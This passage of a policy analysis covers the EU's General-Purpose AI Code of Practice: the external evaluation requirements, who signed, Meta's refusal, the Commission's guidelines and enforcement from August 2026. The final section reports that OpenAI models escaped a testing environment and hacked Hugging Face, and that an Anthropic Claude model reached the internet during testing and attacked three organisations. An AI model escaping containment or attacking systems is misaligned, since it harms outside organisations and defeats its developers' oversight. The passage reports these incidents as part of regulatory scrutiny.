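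Suppose a company has had a chatbot model on the EU market since early 2025 and wants to release a successor. The old model can serve as a "safe reference model" because it was on the market before the Code was published, the company knows it well, and nobody has good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The company then compares the two models risk by risk.

On biological weapons, the new model scores no higher than the old one on the relevant benchmarks. The company foresees no new way the model could cause harm and knows of no design change that would increase the danger, so it can skip external evaluation for that risk. On cyber offence, the new model is much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the exception does not apply and the company has to look for outside evaluators.

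The company might look for external evaluators through a public call lasting 20 business days. The evaluators need expertise in cyber offence and in testing models, adequate security of their own, and an agreement to keep commercial secrets. The company must give them enough computing power and adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes access to a version with the fewest safety measures. The evaluators also need enough time, and the chapter suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The call and the testing would take about eight weeks if done one after the other, though the company could start searching while it was still training the model.

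If the company cannot find a qualified evaluator, it can rely on the other exception. It must count the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it can still go ahead. Even when evaluators do test the model, the company decides whether to release it, and explains to the AI Office whether and how their findings influenced the decision.

After releasing a new model, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to it, unless it qualifies as similarly safe for the risk in question. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The Act contains nothing so specific, although Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from a model's use.

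The industry's objection is stronger here than on copyright or the list of risks, because the recital leaves a choice between internal and external testing, while the Code makes external testing the default for a model that is riskier than its predecessors. The best reply is that "as appropriate" in the recital implies that some cases call for external testing, and a new model with more dangerous capabilities is a good candidate. A company that disagrees can decline to sign and defend its internal testing to the AI Office. CCIA's description of the measure as compulsory third-party assessment fits the final text poorly, since a provider can release its model without external evaluation if it searches honestly for an evaluator and finds none.

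There is also a good practical case for outside testers. A company that has spent heavily on a model and announced a launch date is badly placed to judge whether it has tested hard enough. The European technology policy think tank interface (2025) argued during the last comment round that stringent third-party assessments protect the integrity of companies' safety processes and give European businesses the assurance they need to build on the models. Many of DIGITALEUROPE's own members buy models they cannot test themselves, so the second argument should appeal to them.

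The worry about a shortage of qualified evaluators was genuine, and the AI Office was still working on it a year after the Code came out. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), issued in June, invited experts to a workshop on how qualified and independent evaluators should be. The AI Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended on 15 July. The office proposed a system for scoring evaluators, who should know the risk in question, be skilled at testing and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants were broadly positive but wanted clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence.

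The AI Office published its report on the workshop on 21 October 2026. The European Commission's accompanying announcement, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, bases the role of outside evaluators on Article 55(1)(b), the general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, rather than on the narrower duty to evaluate models. The general duty is easier to defend as a legal basis for the Code, though Article 55(1)(b) doesn't mention outside evaluators either. The office says its views may change as the field develops. Until it settles the scoring system, a provider must judge for itself whether an evaluator is "adequately qualified", and a provider that rejects every candidate can claim the exception for a failed search.

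## The final Code, who signed it and what followed

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the May deadline. The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for every provider of a GPAI model, and the Safety and Security chapter is for the few providers of models with systemic risk.

The Transparency chapter is the least demanding. It contains a standard form for documenting a model, and according to Andrews, providers have to give regulators the information meant for them only when a regulator requests it and states the legal basis. Under the Copyright chapter, signatories also promise not to circumvent paywalls, to keep their crawlers off known piracy websites, and to put someone in the company in charge of the copyright policy. The Safety and Security chapter requires far more work. Before placing a model on the market,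 a provider has to write a Model Report on how it assesses and mitigates systemic risks, and then keep the report current, according to the law firm Jones Day (2025). Signatories also have to estimate when their models might pass the highest risk tiers.

### Reactions in July 2025

CCIA Europe was still dissatisfied with the final Code. In *AI Act* (2025), a statement published the same day as the Code, it accepted that the safety measures were clearer but called them overly prescriptive, giving external evaluations as an example. It said the copyright section had become worse, and objected to complaint-handling mechanisms, requirements for search engines and a vague process for developing new opt-outs. It also said signatories remained "at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories".

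BSA (2025) was much more positive. It welcomed better protection of trade secrets and "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act", but still found some provisions concerning. CCIA said on the same day that key measures went beyond that scope. Both could be right, because BSA was comparing the final text with the drafts and CCIA with the Act. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a third trade association, did not judge the Code. Its policy director told Andrews that companies would have to decide whether it was workable, and asked for clear guidelines and enough time to comply.

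DIGITALEUROPE does not appear to have published a reaction to the final Code.

According to Andrews, five of the MEPs who had protested about the third draft alleged that the Commission had allowed public transparency measures to be removed at the last minute and the provisions on risk to be weakened. They also complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted. One of the five, Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act, still credited the MEPs with securing provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He said providers had obtained "important concessions" and had no excuse not to uphold the Code.

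Some European AI companies, including the French developer Mistral, also asked for a two-year delay to the Act itself, which the Commission refused, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Mistral then signed the Code, which was sensible because once the company knew that the duties would apply in August, the Code was the most predictable way to meet them.

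### The Commission's guidelines

On 18 July the Commission published the guidelines that companies had been waiting for since the first draft. Under the main test for downstream modifiers, a company that modifies another provider's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier working paper. Its duties then cover only the modification. The threshold is an "indicative criterion", so the Commission could still reach a different conclusion in an unusual case.

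If a developer used 3 × 10^24 operations to train a language model with 100 billion parameters, a machine builder that fine-tunes the model would become a provider only by using more than 10^24 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of technical manuals would therefore take about 6 × 10^19 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. TechInformed reported that Commission officials expected modifiers to reach the threshold "rarely, if at all".

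Under the Commission's guidelines, manufacturers that had worried about becoming providers by accident had much less reason to worry. DIGITALEUROPE had wanted a different test, written into the Act, but the guidelines gave its members that fine-tune models most of the practical benefit without new legislation. However, the Commission can revise the guidelines far more easily than legislators can amend the Act, and it expects to do so as the technology changes.

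Orrick describes several other clarifications:

- When the original provider develops its own model further, for example by fine-tuning it, the result still counts as the same model.
- Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 don't have to retrain them, or make them "unlearn" material, if that isn't feasible. They must disclose and justify any gaps in their information about the model.
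- An open-source licence can restrict uses that would pose significant risks to public safety, security or fundamental rights.
- If a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market may become the provider instead.

The second and third points partly met DIGITALEUROPE's June requests, but the Commission did not give older models a lasting exemption.

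The Commission also used the guidelines to make signing more attractive. It would focus on checking whether signatories followed the Code, and might reduce a fine if they had. Non-signatories would have to report to the AI Office on how they complied, and could expect more requests for information. This responds fairly directly to CCIA's complaint that signatories would be worse off. But Orrick points out that the Commission did not identify a legal basis for expecting non-signatories to report without a request. Critics who thought the Chairs had exceeded the Act could have made the same complaint about the Commission here.

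### Approval of the Code

The Commission confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the Code was adequate. Article 56(6) of the Act required the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, to each assess whether the Code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission's opinion left the Board to issue its own assessment, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Board also found the Code adequate.

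The Commission approved the Code even though it has no formal performance indicators. It accepted the Code's reporting mechanisms for the time being but wanted metrics in later versions, according to BABL AI's *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool* (2025). Metrics would make it easier to tell whether a signatory was keeping its promises, but they would also make the Code more prescriptive, and CCIA already disliked how prescriptive it was.

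The Code remained voluntary after its approval, and signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office has said it will review the Code at least every two years, which suggests a first review by the summer of 2027. Signatories can decide whether to sign any updated version.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, that 26 companies were among the first to sign. Providers with a model already on the market had to sign before that date, while others could join later.

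In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code:

- large US companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow;
- other model developers, including Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Cohere;
- smaller or less well-known companies, such as Pleias, LINAGORA, Domyn and Fastweb.

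The list was longer in April 2026, when it contained 28 full signatories. Eight small organisations, including Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology, are no longer on it, and AI Studio Delta has joined. No large developer left. The Commission gives no reason for the departures on its page. Some organisations may have concluded that they weren't providers of GPAI models, but that is a guess.

Several companies signed with reservations. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. Microsoft's head of European government affairs said that the Act would benefit from simplification. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial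 signatories released*. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta refused to sign and stayed on the market, but the prospect of closer supervision for non-signatories was meant to put pressure on companies to sign.

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. TechInformed reports that xAI accused the rest of the Code of "overreach".

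The first list of signatories included no Chinese companies, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were still missing in September 2026. The Act applies to them anyway if they place models on the EU market. Of the five large technology companies that belonged to DIGITALEUROPE and attended the provider workshops, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had signed, while Apple and Meta had not. With its members divided, the association would have struggled to tell other companies whether to sign.

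### Meta's refusal and the charge of overreach

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, the day the guidelines came out, that it would not sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). He also said that Meta shared other businesses' concerns about "over-reach", according to a Reuters report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

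CCIA, of which Meta is a member, had been making this charge since December 2024. Kaplan's statement adds little to it because he doesn't say which measures he means. "Far beyond" is hard to defend for the final text as a whole, since the Chairs had removed or softened several of the requirements that were hardest to derive from the Act.

Meta's choice is also hard to explain by scope alone, because the company could have signed a single chapter. xAI also complained of overreach, but it accepted the chapter with the external evaluations and rejected the two that mainly cover paperwork and copyright. Google had worries much like Meta's but signed all three chapters. The companies broadly agreed on the Code's faults but evidently differed on whether those faults outweighed the benefits of signing.

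Kaplan's point about legal uncertainty is more persuasive, since the Code offers no safe harbour and courts had not settled basic questions about AI and copyright, but not signing also creates uncertainties.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not fine providers for breaching the GPAI rules in the first year the rules applied. Since 2 August 2026 it can, and the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and have models taken off the market, as 高 (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can also be punished just for refusing an information request, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Enforcement for models launched before August 2025 begins in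 August 2027.

The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office therefore depends heavily on information from others. Signatories send it their safety documents, and since February 2026 they have also met with it in a Signatory Taskforce. The office chairs the taskforce, which is meant to help signatories apply the Code consistently. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July, covered safety and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

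The office has also opened a secure tool for whistleblowers and a complaints channel for companies that build on other providers' models, as described in EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The complaints channel could be useful to many of DIGITALEUROPE's members, because a software company that can't get adequate documentation from its model supplier can now report the supplier to the regulator.

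The 2026 amendments to the Act left this system largely unchanged. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists one change that concerns GPAI, which clarifies the AI Office's power to supervise AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and sets out exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and banking. The list contains no change to the duties in Articles 53 and 55, no exemption for older models and no independent AI Office. The amendments did more for industrial companies, because legislators delayed the rules for high-risk systems and stopped the Act from applying directly to machinery.

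### The first test: OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies are full signatories of the Code. According to 高's article, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

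They handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, as summarised in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said on 14 October that the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The industry had fought hardest to keep external evaluation out of the Code.

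Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that a spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Signing the Code may reduce any fine, but it doesn't protect a company from investigation.

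The Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers argue that they fall outside the AI Office's authority. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55(1)(b) strengthens the Commission's position because it covers risks from development as well as release. But the Commission had promised that the AI Office would explain how providers' obligations apply during development, and Orrick found no significant explanation in the guidelines. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may be unable to fine signatories for breaking their promises about how they run internal tests.
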